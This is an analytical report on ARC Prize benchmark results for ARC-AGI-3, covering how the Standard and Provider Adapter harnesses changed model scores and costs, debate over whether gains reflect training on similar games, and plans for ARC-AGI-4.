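By September ARC Prize was reporting scores from two kinds of harness. Its Standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. A Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $18,817.

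The adapter affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 98.4% at each of the four highest reasoning levels. Without it, the score fell from 62.7% at the highest of these levels to 38.6% at the lowest, while the cost rose from about $26,000 to $48,000. A model that reasons less about each move needs more moves, and ARC Prize pays for each one.

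Astra needed both a better model and a usable memory to reach 99.9%, so Constantin (2026) goes too far in crediting the software for the score in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's two settings do much the same job as the adapter, but they took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, on easier games. With ARC Prize's own harness, Astra also scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

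The adapter score is probably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking one move ago. The standard score is better for checking what models can do under identical conditions, although the same software does not affect all models equally if some companies train theirs to rely on retained reasoning. ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it has to trust the provider about what happens there.

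Which model is ahead depends on whether the standard setup or the adapters are used. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard setup but trailed it by about two with the adapters. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated also depends on the setup. With the adapters, the leading models scored between 97% and 100% within nine months of the launch, while the standard setup still separated them clearly.

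### Whether the new games prevented practice

Higher scores on ARC-AGI-3's games raised the same suspicion as higher scores on the puzzles. The Decoder compared Claude Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, where it was level with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

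Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games, but could not tell what Anthropic had trained the model on. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two games are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that keeping the private games unlike the public ones may not be enough, since a developer can train a model on puzzle games in general.

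### ARC-AGI-4 and the meaning of a low first score

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. The leading models will probably do badly at first because ARC Prize looks for tasks that they cannot do, so a low score at launch would mainly confirm that it had found some.

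Low scores have lasted for less time on each new version of ARC-AGI. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that language models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 then reached 75.7% in December 2024, five years after the benchmark's release. The first verified score above 50% came less than nine months after launch on ARC-AGI-2, and just over five months after launch on ARC-AGI-3.

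Three benchmarks from one organisation are a small sample, and the companies had a strong incentive to do well on each. Models that answer without reasoning still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, so the early low scores reflected a real limit of those models. That limit stopped holding scores down when companies started selling models that reason before answering, and nothing in four years of low results showed when that would happen.

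GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 partly reflected the test harness, which kept deleting the model's reasoning. A low score suggests a lasting weakness only if it persists under different settings and then in the next generation of models. GPT-5.5's 0.43% in May did not meet the second condition, since a newer model had scored higher by September.

According to R&D World, ARC Prize cautions that saturating ARC-AGI-3 does not prove general intelligence, because its games are bounded and always respond to the same move in the same way. In April 2026 the foundation had written that machines able to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach". In December it cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with Claude, as an example of AI working through an open problem that people had already formalised. ARC-AGI-4 will have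 to distinguish the ability to solve such problems from invention.
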